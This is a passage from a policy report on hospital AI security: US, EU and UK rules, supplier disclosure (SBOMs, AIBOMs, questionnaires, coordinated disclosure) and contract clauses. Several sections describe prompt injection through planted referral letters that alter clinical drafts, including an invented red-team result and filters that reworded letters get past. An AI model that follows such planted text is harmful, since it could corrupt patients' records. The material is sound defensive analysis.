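The proposal would also require business associates to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating their contingency plans. This is narrower than 24-hour notice of a breach, though people sometimes describe it that way. For example, the note tool's supplier would have to tell the hospital within a day if ransomware took down its servers and it switched to backups. If someone copied transcripts without disrupting the service, only the existing breach rule would apply, which gives a business associate up to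 60 days after discovery to notify the hospital.

HHS has neither finalised the proposal nor dropped it. In mid-2026 the department moved it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and delayed the target date from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects only some of the proposals to survive, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* notes that the department's fall agenda kept the July 2027 date. Hospitals would then have some months to comply, so HIPAA is unlikely to require yearly penetration tests before early 2028.

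A different HIPAA rule became final on 19 November 2026. It amends the Privacy Rule, which governs matters such as patients' access to their records, and does not change the Security Rule. Some people have called it a security update, but National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* warns against this confusion. The new rule requires hospitals to amend their contracts with business associates, in most cases by 18 January 2028, which is a convenient opportunity to add security terms. Until the proposed Security Rule update is settled, the existing Security Rule remains fully enforceable (Clark Hill, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*).

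### European Union

Three EU laws matter here, and only one of them is about AI.

The Medical Device Regulation is in force and places brief security duties on manufacturers. They must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also tell users what hardware, network and security measures the product needs, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation does not list attacks on models. The stroke model's risk class is high enough that a notified body, which is an independent assessment body, must check it before sale.

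NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, places duties directly on hospitals that are medium-sized or larger. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. When they have a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. Ireland still hadn't passed one when Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* came out, and the EU is already considering amendments to NIS2.

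Article 15 of the AI Act sets the most specific security duty of any law discussed here. High-risk AI systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't yet apply to any hospital product. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and some insurance decisions, the date is 2 December 2027. Both dates apply whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

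An AI system already on the market by August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. The amendment's recitals say to apply this exemption by type and model, so a hospital that buys a stroke model in 2029 might receive one that never had to meet Article 15 because the supplier launched it in 2027. The original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed, which could help publicly run hospitals.

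The European Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects patients at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers don't have to meet both. Most of Article 15 will probably still apply, because device law contains little about attacks on models, but this is a guess, as the Commission hasn't adopted a text yet.

### United Kingdom

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that run from design to the end of a system's life. It divides responsibility between developers, who build the model or system, and system operators, who deploy it. A hospital is usually an operator. Under the code, developers must test a system before release, and operators must test it before deployment with the developers' help. The code recommends independent testers with relevant skills. Developers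 must also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Neither HIPAA nor the FDA's cybersecurity guidance clearly requires this for a new set of weights.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Like the code, the standard is voluntary. It is mainly useful to hospitals in purchasing, because they can cite it by number in a tender and ask suppliers for evidence that they meet each provision.

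The National Health Service (NHS) can influence suppliers more through its purchasing than the code can as guidance. Suppliers of digital products to the NHS in England go through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. On the original 2021 form, suppliers were asked for a summary of an external penetration test from the previous 12 months. The American proposal, which is not yet law, would require testing at roughly the same frequency. However, the NHS test was about common weaknesses in web applications, so a note tool could pass it without anyone having tried prompt injection.

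### Status in December 2026

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Device manufacturers | Binding law |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Device manufacturers | Final, voluntary |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Device manufacturers | Draft, top priority for fiscal 2027 |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals and companies handling their patient data | Binding law |
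| HIPAA security proposal, January 2025 | The same | Proposal, final rule forecast for July 2027 |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Device manufacturers | Binding law |
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large hospitals, some suppliers | Binding where countries have passed national laws |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Suppliers of high-risk AI | Law passed, applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| AI security code and EN 304 223 (UK, ETSI) | Developers and operators of AI | Voluntary |
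| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (England) | Suppliers to the NHS | Purchasing criteria |
| HSCC guide (US) | Hospitals and their suppliers | Voluntary |

### The stroke model and the note tool

The stroke model is a medical device under US law, which exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions but never software that analyses medical images. A supplier that wants to sell the model in the US has to convince the FDA that the model is secure, provide an SBOM and keep issuing patches. HIPAA makes the hospital responsible for the server the model runs on, so the hospital decides who can log in and change the cutoff.

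The note tool is probably not a device in the US as long as it only writes up what the doctor and patient said, because Congress excluded most administrative and record-keeping software from the legal definition. If it isn't a device, Section 524B doesn't apply, and neither does the FDA's draft guidance on AI, which covers only software that meets that definition (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). No regulator would then review the tool before sale, and no device law would require the supplier to test or patch it.

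HIPAA fills part of this gap. The supplier must control access to the transcripts, assess its risks and report breaches. But HIPAA protects data, and it defines integrity as data not being altered or destroyed without authorisation. If the supplier replaces the language model and the drafts get worse, this does not appear to breach any provision, because nobody has broken in or altered a stored record, and the supplier was authorised to run its own software. If the hospital wants notice of model changes, or a test for prompt injection, it has to get them through the contract.

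The product that can read and write to patients' records, and that takes in text from strangers, therefore gets less outside scrutiny than the stroke model, which sorts a reading list. Device law classifies products by medical purpose, which is a poor guide to how attractive they are to an attacker. This approach still has some logic, since a wrong result from the stroke model can kill someone within hours and a clinician checks every note.

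A tool's legal status can also change after purchase. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support describes which functions may fall outside device law. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or even one marketing claim can change whether a product counts as a device. If an update that the hospital barely noticed let the note tool suggest a diagnosis from the conversation, the tool might become a device. Suppliers have an incentive to understate such features to avoid device regulation.

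Europe has a similar gap. If the note tool isn't a medical device, it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 15 won't apply to it in 2028 or later. The General Data Protection Regulation does apply, and it requires appropriate security for personal data. England has gone furthest towards closing the gap. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient documentation treats a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as a likely medical device. However, most such tools would be in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance without an outside check.

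### Should the rules be binding?

The US debate is mostly about proposed changes to HIPAA. HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the law, received 4,700 comments on the proposal. In December 2025 more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS to withdraw it, citing cost and unrealistic deadlines. The office's director, Paula Stannard, replied that there is "a very high cost of doing nothing", including ransoms, repairs, lawsuits and her office's investigations, though she had not decided which proposals to keep (TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*). The American Hospital Association wanted the requirements to be voluntary and objected in particular to the 72-hour restoration rule, but it didn't join the call for withdrawal (Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*).

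The official cost estimate is about $9 billion in the first year, but reports differ on later years. Mondaq's *Stay Off The HIPAA Wall Of Shame* gives around $6 billion a year, while InformationWeek's *New Cybersecurity Rules Coming for Health Care* gives $6 billion for the next four years combined. The five-year total would be about $33 billion using the first figure and $15 billion using the second. The yearly figure is more believable, because the cost of annual tests, scans and audits shouldn't fall by five-sixths after the first year.

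To cover its cost of $6 billion a year, the rule would have to prevent losses equal to two or three Change Healthcare attacks annually, going by Rahi and colleagues' figure of $2.4 billion for that attack. The figure surely leaves out much of the harm, such as delayed care and the exposure of patients' data, which nobody has a good way of pricing.

Small hospitals have the strongest complaint, because the tests and scans would be compulsory regardless of size and a rural hospital with two IT staff would have to buy most of them from outside. If the money came out of the budget for replacing old servers, the hospital could comply with the rules but be less safe. Binding rules also become outdated. HHS last updated the Security Rule in 2013, and if the FDA had made its January 2025 list of AI threats compulsory, manufacturers would now have to document overfitting but not prompt injection.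 A voluntary document like the HSCC guide is much easier to revise.

However, voluntary guidance works least well for the same small hospitals. A large health system can refuse to buy until the supplier has completed the HSCC guide's questionnaire, but a hospital with 25 beds will get the standard contract. A legal duty on the supplier protects both equally, and it costs the small hospital little beyond its share of a slightly higher price.

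This suggests putting the expensive duties on suppliers. Three products dominate note drafting at hospitals that use Epic, so one thorough test of each product a year would cover most of those installations. Each hospital would still have to check its own settings, accounts and access tokens, but that is far less work than testing the product from scratch. Section 524B already works roughly this way for devices. The HIPAA proposal would require a yearly test from the note tool's supplier, as a business associate, but also from every hospital, and HHS's summary includes no requirement that either test cover the model.

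## What should a supplier disclose about threats and weaknesses?

Device law probably doesn't cover the note tool, so a hospital has to rely on the supplier for most of what it learns about the tool's weaknesses. Disclosure matters before purchase, when the hospital can still decide not to buy, and again when somebody finds a new weakness in a product already in use.

### Documents to request before purchase

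The SBOM is the most standardised of these documents. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in 13 other countries, an SBOM should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The SBOM should also list the components' own components. If a flaw turns up in an image-decoding library, a hospital can search its SBOMs to find out in minutes whether the stroke model contains that library.

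However, the SBOM may leave out the stroke model's weights, its most important part, because CISA allows authors to omit files that aren't code. Hosted products are also a problem, because they change so often that new SBOMs could arrive faster than a hospital can process them. CISA acknowledges this and hasn't settled how often suppliers should send them.

CISA also wants authors to label each gap as unknown or withheld. A hospital can negotiate for withheld information, but an "unknown" label means the supplier doesn't know what is in its own product.

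In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on the minimum contents of an AIBOM. These include who made each model, how they trained it, which datasets they used and where the product sends data. The group considered adding a separate item on how much a system may decide on its own, but did not include one. A hospital could therefore receive a complete AIBOM for an agent and still not know whether the agent can place orders without approval.

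Much of this information is missing from the documentation of public models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and even that is inflated by 20 points for basic fields that every AIBOM had. Only 39% named any datasets, and the category for AI-specific documentation, such as limitations and evaluations, averaged 20%. A commercial supplier may keep better records of its own models, but if it built on a public model, it can't pass on facts that the model's makers never recorded.

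Medical device manufacturers can also disclose security information on a voluntary standard form, the MDS2 (Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security). *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* (Stein, Pilgermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a form with 216 fields, which the manufacturer answers with "Yes", "No", "N/A" or "See Note". The fields cover matters such as communication protocols, encryption, logins and patching. The fixed format makes products easy to compare, but a "Yes" for encryption may mean only that the device supports it, and the hospital may still have to switch it on. The standards body lists NEMA's *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* (2019) as the current edition, so the form is older than the language models hospitals now use and is a poor place to look for answers about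 prompt injection. The note tool's supplier may never have filled one in, since the form is meant for devices.

A threat model is the supplier's analysis of who might attack the product, how they might do it, and what would stop them. It shows which attacks the supplier has thought about, but not whether the defences work. A hospital can compare it with three threats to ambient documentation listed by the Health Sector Coordinating Council: leaked conversations, injection through spoken commands and unauthorised pooling of data. If the note tool's threat model doesn't mention spoken commands, the supplier probably hasn't tested them.

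A penetration test summary normally gives the date, the scope, the number of findings at each level of severity and how many the supplier has fixed. The scope is the part to read first, because testers who report no critical findings may have spent three days on the login page and never sent the model a prompt.

The last document lists the outside AI services that the product uses and the data each one receives. It can be a single page, and for a hosted product it may be the most useful page in the disclosure. Its most common weakness is that it names only the companies the supplier pays directly, not the ones those companies use in turn.

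### An AIBOM for the note tool

The table shows part of an invented AIBOM for the note tool, based on the G7 fields. Company B is also invented.

| Field | Speech model | Note-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The supplier | Company B |
| Version | 3.1, May 2026 | Unknown |
| Lineage | Adapted from a public speech model | Unknown |
| Hash of the weights | Provided | Unknown |
| Training data | Licensed recordings of visits | Link to Company B's public summary |
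| Where it runs | The supplier's servers | Company B's servers, through an API |
| Data it receives | Audio of the visit | Transcript, medication list, recent notes |
| Known vulnerabilities | Link to the supplier's security page | None given |

The right-hand column shows that the supplier doesn't make the model that writes the notes. The supplier can't provide a hash because it has never had the file, and in that case the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to write "unknown". The missing version number is more worrying because it suggests that the supplier's software uses whichever model Company B currently provides. Company B could replace that model at any time, and the supplier could still truthfully say that it had changed nothing.

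Patients' words go to Company B, with which the hospital has no contract, so the hospital needs to know whether the supplier has a HIPAA business associate agreement with that company. It should also ask whether the supplier can keep the model version fixed, and what happens to the tool if Company B withdraws the model. If the hospital keeps a second note tool as a backup, it should check that tool's AIBOM too, because both tools may depend on Company B.

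None of this proves that the entries are true. A digital signature confirms who wrote the document and that nobody has altered it since, but the supplier could still have made a mistake or left out a model.

### Questions for the supplier

Appendix G of the HSCC guide has 25 general questions for suppliers in its Section 2 and 69 AI-specific ones in its Section 3. Small hospitals are supposed to start with a basic set. For security, these eight would be a reasonable choice.

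| Question, shortened | Section and number | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which outside models, APIs and data services do you use? | 3, no. 51 | Company names and the data each one gets |
| Do you run regular penetration tests? | 2, no. 15 | Date, scope, summary and fixes |
| Who can see data in prompt logs? | 2, no. 19 | Job roles and how the supplier restricts access |
| What prevents data poisoning and adversarial inputs? | 3, no. 9 | Who can change the data, and what checks exist |
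| How do you mitigate prompt injection? | 3, no. 21 | Test results, and what a successful attack could reach |
| How do you control model versions and rollback? | 3, no. 31 | How customers hear about a change and how they can reverse it |
| How do you find and fix weaknesses in the model? | 3, no. 38 | A contact for researchers and an example of a past fix |
| How do you report AI incidents and failures? | 3, no. 47 | Who hears about them and how soon |

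Suppliers can answer all eight without telling the hospital anything. Here is an invented answer to the question about prompt injection:

> We take prompt injection very seriously. Our platform uses enterprise-grade, multi-layered guardrails in line with industry best practice, and we hold a current SOC 2 report.

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's assessment of a company's general security controls, and it doesn't normally involve attacking a model. The rest of the answer would fit any product on the market. Compare another invented answer:

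> Instructions hidden in referral letters can still change a draft. In June an outside firm put such instructions into 200 test letters. The instructions changed 58 drafts in version 4.1 and 13 in version 4.2, which has a new filter. The model has no access token, so the worst result we know of is a false statement in the same patient's unsigned draft. We have not tested spoken instructions.

With this answer, the hospital can ask for the firm's report, warn clinicians to take more care with drafts that draw on outside letters, and ask when the supplier will test spoken instructions. The answer also makes claims that could be proved false, which is generally a good sign that a supplier has given real information.

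If a hospital's score sheet deducts points for known weaknesses, a supplier that discloses them looks worse than one that answers vaguely. Hospitals that score suppliers this way will mostly get vague answers.

### From the finder to the hospital

Suppose the stroke model is already in use, and a researcher finds that a malformed scan can make its server run an attacker's code. The usual approach is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the supplier privately and waits to publish until a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes.

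1. The researcher reports the flaw through the supplier's security contact or its bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports.
2. The supplier reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it and writes a patch.
3. The flaw gets a number in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw.
4. The supplier publishes an advisory along with the patch. Advisories for medical devices list the vulnerabilities, affected devices, possible impact and recommended mitigations, according to *Improving Vulnerability Management for Security-by-Design of Medical Devices*.
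5. The hospital checks which version it runs and installs the patch, or isolates the server until it can.

Vulnerability reporting often fails at the first step because the supplier has no public channel for it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no such channel. Only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies, compared with 48% of the companies that make the underlying models. Companies that build applications on generative AI, as the note tool's supplier does, typically had a policy that didn't mention AI.

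The sample came from a market research firm's general lists of AI products, so hospital suppliers may do better or worse. The figures are also over a year old, and policies were changing fast, with seven companies making AI-related updates in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. A reporting channel shows only that a company is willing to hear about weaknesses. There seems to be no good count of how often hospital AI suppliers tell their customers about the weaknesses reported to them. The HSCC guide says that suppliers leave AI-specific risks unreported, but gives no figure.

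A flaw in a library that thousands of products share may have a CVE number before the stroke model's supplier has looked into it. The hospital finds the library in the product's SBOM and needs to know whether the product is at risk. The supplier can answer with an exploitability statement, for example that the product contains the library but never uses the faulty function. CISA recommends two machine-readable formats for sharing such information, VEX and CSAF, and hospital software can match either against an SBOM.

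Automation matters because no hospital can read every new CVE. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In a pilot for organisations that find flaws with AI, the CVE Program asks them to judge whether a flaw would matter in real installations before they assign it a number. Exploitability statements reduce the load further, but the supplier is judging its own product and avoids having to write a patch if it finds the product "not affected". Hospitals should therefore want the supplier to explain its finding.

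### Why prompt injection fits this system badly

This process relies on a flaw being present in certain versions and gone from the next one. Suppose the researcher finds a referral letter that makes the note tool leave out an allergy about one time in five. The letter also works on last year's version, and on a competitor's product that uses the same model from Company B. The supplier can add a filter that blocks this letter, but a reworded one gets through. It is hard to say which version an advisory should list as faulty, or when the supplier could call the problem fixed. The hospital has no patch to install because the model is hosted.

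Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. For this reason the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls it a residual risk that no product can remove, and advises organisations to limit the damage through careful design.

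Companies disagree about whether their disclosure programmes should cover such weaknesses. Piao and colleagues found only 14 mentions of prompt injection in the policies they sampled, of which 10 (71%) were in policies that accepted reports of it. For jailbreaking, in which a user prompts a model to break its safety rules, the figure was 3 of 11. The reasons for exclusion included that the behaviour was expected, had no demonstrable security impact, couldn't be reproduced consistently or couldn't be patched. Some of these reasons are fair. For instance, a jailbreak that affects only the user's own session matters little to most companies. Poor reproducibility is a weaker reason in a hospital, where a letter that causes a model to omit an allergy from one draft in five is still dangerous.

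Companies were much more willing to accept weaknesses that they could define by their result, such as one customer reading another's data. This suggests splitting a prompt injection report in two. If the planted letter lets an attacker open another patient's chart, the surrounding software has an ordinary authorisation flaw, with faulty versions and a patch, and the flaw can go through the CVE process. The second part would cover the model's tendency to follow planted text. Here the supplier could give the attack's success rate in a stated test, the date of the test, what an attack can reach and what the hospital can do in the meantime. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidelines already include a field for security metrics, where this rate would fit.

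### How much should suppliers reveal?

Suppliers often argue that detailed disclosure helps attackers, and there is some evidence for this. Stein and colleagues gave language models the MDS2 forms and SBOMs of real medical devices, along with public vulnerability data, and the models produced technically coherent attack plans. The researchers worked under controlled conditions and didn't validate the plans in real hospitals. But they chose models small enough to run on consumer hardware, and better ones are available now.

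However, they got the documents through agreements with manufacturers and other authorised sources. Their result is a good reason to keep an SBOM off the public internet, but not to withhold it from a customer, who can use the same analysis to find and fix the weaknesses. CISA similarly says that suppliers may control who gets an SBOM but shouldn't stop authorised recipients from sharing it with each other or loading it into trusted security tools.

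The argument for withholding attack details is stronger for prompt injection. Coordinated disclosure works because a vulnerability only has to stay secret until a patch is out, but prompt injection may never be completely patched. Publishing the exact wording of a successful attack could therefore help attackers for years. Hospitals need to know that referral letters can carry the attack, how often it works and what it can reach, but they don't need the wording.

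Suppliers may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A supplier has good reason to protect its weights, its training methods and perhaps its prompts, but an AIBOM can name a model and describe its data without revealing any of these. Some suppliers may be more anxious to hide that their product is mostly Company B's model with a well-written prompt. Disclosing this is commercially awkward, but the hospital needs to know because it is sending patients' conversations to Company B.

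Suppliers talk less openly about liability. A written admission that 13 of 200 planted letters changed a draft could be used as evidence in court if a patient is later harmed, and a confident answer in a questionnaire could become a binding promise. Lawyers therefore have reason to prefer vague answers. But silence is risky too, because a supplier that knew about a weakness and told nobody may look worse in court than one that warned its customers. Which risk is greater depends on the contract and the country.

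Sharing information in confidence deals with most of the first two objections and a little of the third. The supplier could publish its security contact, its advisories and the names of its outside AI companies. Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement would also get the SBOM, the AIBOM, the threat model and the test summary. The supplier could let the hospital's security staff read the full test report without keeping a copy. The HSCC guide already suggests confidential test results and outside auditors bound to secrecy.

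Such an agreement makes it hard for hospitals to warn each other. A hospital that learns that planted letters can change the note tool's drafts may have to keep quiet while another hospital buys the same version. The guide's sample contract lets both sides report safety events to regulators, but that wording doesn't cover warning another hospital.

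## Which security terms belong in the contract?

A supplier's answers to a security questionnaire may not bind it unless the contract makes them binding. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Model Contract-Language for MedTech Cybersecurity* (2025) includes a clause in which the supplier promises that its answers to the hospital's security assessments are complete and accurate. With that clause in the contract, the hospital can claim a breach if the note tool's supplier wrote that it tests for prompt injection but has never done so.

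Hospitals and device makers drafted this device contract together. It has 48 clauses, none of which deals with AI models. The HSCC guide has newer wording that covers them. Its Appendix E offers 17 sample clauses for the commercial contract, and Appendix F covers the business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires before a supplier handles patient data. A hospital will probably want to borrow from both documents, because the device contract is stronger on accounts, logs and patches.

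### Access, encryption and logs

The HSCC guide's security clause requires multi-factor authentication for all users, AES-256 encryption for stored data and TLS 1.3 for data in transit. These terms guard against an intruder who has one stolen password, a copied disk or a tap on the network. Hospital staff can see whether the login requires a second factor and which encryption the connection uses, but they depend on an auditor to check the supplier's disks. The clause covers people but not programs, so the note tool's access tokens need their own terms.

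The device contract requires the supplier to disclose every account on the product and remove those nobody needs. This guards against a forgotten maintenance account with a widely known password. If the stroke model's server has an account that isn't on the supplier's list, the supplier has broken the clause.

The same contract requires products to record logins, account changes and "major application configuration changes", and lets the customer review the logs at any time. For the stroke model, such a log would show who raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.95. A supplier might argue that changing one number isn't a major change, so the contract should name the cutoff. Log access matters even more for hosted products. Developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building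 Defensible AI Governance*. A hospital can check whether the logs exist by asking for a sample before go-live.

### Tests and audits

The HSCC guide's sample contract requires a yearly penetration test by a qualified third party, who can find weaknesses that the supplier's own staff have overlooked or would rather not look for. However, this requirement doesn't oblige the supplier to share the report or include the model in the test. A separate clause on quality documentation does require security test results, including resistance to adversarial inputs, with each model version. The simplest fix is to add a deadline for sending the hospital a summary of the test's scope and unfixed findings, so that the hospital knows the supplier is in breach if nothing arrives by then.

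The device contract is weaker on testing. A customer can request a test of a hosted product, but the supplier does the testing itself or hires a firm "of the Supplier's choosing". Suppliers have a fair reason to want control, because a careless tester could expose other hospitals' data, but they also have an interest in picking a lenient one. A hospital could let the supplier choose the firm but keep the right to approve the scope of the test.

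Audit rights let the hospital check promises that it can't verify from outside, such as deleting transcripts after 30 days. The guide's wording allows the hospital to inspect systems and data handling on 30 days' notice, and gives the supplier another 30 days to fix any problems found. That is fine for a routine visit but too slow after an incident, when logs may disappear within days, so the contract should also allow audits at short notice after incidents. Most hospitals will never send auditors and will read a SOC 2 report instead. The sample audit clause requires that report annually only for Critical products, so it doesn't cover the stroke model (High) or the note tool (Medium).

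### Changes to the model

The sample clause on updates requires the supplier to provide release notes, including all changes to the model, at least 30 days before an update. The supplier must first install the update in the hospital's test environment. The hospital may delay or reject it, and the supplier must support a return to the previous version. These terms guard against unauthorised model changes by the supplier.

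The guide's sample contract text is weaker than its explanation. According to the explanation, hospitals should require approval before the supplier changes the model architecture, default security settings, data processing or integrations. The sample text only lets the hospital delay or reject updates that "do not meet validation criteria", so a hospital that never wrote any criteria would have little basis for doing either. A separate clause requires written approval, but for changes that affect how the product handles patient data. A supplier could argue that neither clause covers new weights in the same architecture, a reworded prompt or a different cutoff. A better contract would list what counts as a change: weights, model version, prompts, cutoffs, filters, document sources and outside AI companies.

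Notice of model changes is harder to guarantee for the note tool, because the model that writes the notes belongs to Company B, another invented firm. The supplier can't give 30 days' notice of a change if it learns of it only on the day. The contract can require the supplier to use a fixed model version where Company B offers one, and to pass on any notice from Company B within a day or so.

Updates can also undo security settings. The device contract requires the supplier either to leave the customer's settings unchanged or to warn that a patch may alter them. Staff can detect a breach of this term by comparing the settings before and after each update. Detecting an unannounced change to the model takes technical checks, which are easier when the model runs on the hospital's own server than when it is hosted elsewhere.

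*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on the governance of clinical AI, recommends a further right to pause, restrict or disable the product when the conditions for its use no longer hold. A hospital that finds an unapproved change and must act immediately needs this right more than the right to reject the next release.

### Subcontractors and patient data

The guide's Appendix F requires the supplier to have a business associate agreement with every outside AI company before that company receives patient data. Each agreement must impose the same restrictions that bind the supplier. The device contract also makes the supplier responsible for its subcontractors' compliance. Without these terms, if Company B leaked transcripts, the hospital might have no contract under which to make a claim. The hospital can ask for evidence of each agreement and compare the company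 names with those in the AIBOM. The supplier should explain any company that appears in only one of the two lists.

Appendix F also forbids the supplier to train models on patient data without written consent. *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests considering limits on de-identified data, usage records, prompts and outputs as well. This is partly a security matter, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, and deleting the original transcripts doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Appendix F therefore requires the supplier to dispose of models trained on patient data when the agreement ends. A breach of the training ban would be very hard to detect from outside, so the hospital would probably learn of it from an audit, a leak or a former employee.

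### How quickly must the supplier report an incident?

A hospital can revoke a stolen access token within minutes of learning about the theft, but the council's two documents give five different deadlines for telling the hospital.

| Where the figure appears | Deadline |
|---|---|
| HSCC guide, chapter on contracts | 24 to 48 hours for security incidents |
| HSCC guide, chapter on incident response | 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
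| HSCC guide, sample commercial clause | 2 hours for critical incidents, 24 hours for others |
| HSCC guide, sample business associate agreement | 2 days after discovery |
| Device contract | 5 days after the supplier determines that there was a breach or an effect on the customer's systems |

The guide presents its figures as examples, so the hospital has to choose its own deadlines for reporting incidents. For critical incidents, the contract could require the supplier to tell the hospital what to disconnect within 2 hours and to give a fuller account within 24 to 48 hours. A supplier will object that it knows almost nothing two hours after the first alert, and that early warnings will often be false alarms. This is true, but letting the supplier leave the explanation for the later account would meet most of the objection. Less urgent incidents could keep the 24-hour limit.

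When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it is. The two-hour sample clause doesn't specify a starting point. The device contract's five days begin only once the supplier has confirmed the problem, which could be weeks after someone noticed odd traffic. "Within two hours of reasonable suspicion" is a far stronger term than "within two hours of confirmation". The contract should also define "critical" by effect, for example any theft of credentials for the hospital's systems or any tampering with a clinical model, because otherwise the supplier will decide which incidents are critical. Since the commercial contract and the business associate agreement may give different deadlines, one of them should state that the shorter applies.

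A hospital can easily miss that a supplier gave notice late. To check, it can ask for the post-incident report to include the time of the supplier's first alert, then compare that with the time the supplier warned the hospital. This check won't work if the supplier never reports the incident, because there will be no post-incident report.

The device contract gives the supplier three business days to report a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, and 30 days to report any other that poses an unacceptable risk to patients.

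### Reconnecting after an incident

A supplier that has just recovered from an attack will want its customers back online quickly. If the intruder is still inside, the restored connection leads into the hospital. The guide's sample clause therefore sets conditions after any serious incident:

- a report on the cause, the scope and the repairs;
- evidence that the supplier has removed the threat and patched the vulnerabilities;
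- an updated risk assessment;
- a certificate from the supplier's head of security;
- if attackers may have compromised the supplier's own infrastructure, an independent penetration test that finds no lingering threat.

The hospital may keep the product isolated until it is satisfied. A supplier that reconnects without permission breaches the clause, and the hospital's firewall logs should record the connection. Better still, the hospital can disable the supplier's accounts and tokens on its own side, so that only the hospital can restore access.

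An independent test may take weeks. Clinicians can type their own notes for that long, but a stroke service that has come to rely on automatic alerts may be worse off without them. In the American Hospital Association's *HSCC issues guidance, updated cybersecurity model contract language* (2025), the association's cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, recommends adding resilience and redundancy requirements to device contracts. For the stroke model, this could mean a version that keeps running on the hospital's server when every link to the supplier is cut.

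### Who pays?

Liability terms give the supplier a financial reason to prevent attacks. The guide's sample caps the supplier's total liability, except for breaches of confidentiality or data security, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law.

Patient harm isn't among the exceptions to the cap, even though the guide warns against capping liability for it inappropriately. Suppose the supplier carelessly ships a stroke model that misses a quarter of blocked arteries. The cap applies, because no data has leaked and the carelessness falls short of gross negligence. A hospital that uses the sample should add an exception for injury caused by a defective or altered model. If the supplier refuses, a common compromise is a higher cap for such claims, which ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* calls a "supercap".

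The sample contract also gives the hospital a credit for downtime but not for late notice of security incidents. The supplier guarantees 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and each further 0.1% of downtime earns the hospital a 5% credit. If the supplier reports a critical incident nine days late, the hospital can sue, or threaten to terminate over a breach of contract that the supplier can no longer undo. A fixed credit for late notice would be easier to enforce than either remedy.

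The device contract is more specific about the cost of a data breach. If the supplier or its subcontractor caused the breach through negligence or by failing to meet its obligations, the supplier pays for notifying patients and for remedies such as credit monitoring. None of this helps if a small supplier goes bankrupt, so the hospital should also ask about the supplier's insurance.

### Clauses that can defeat security

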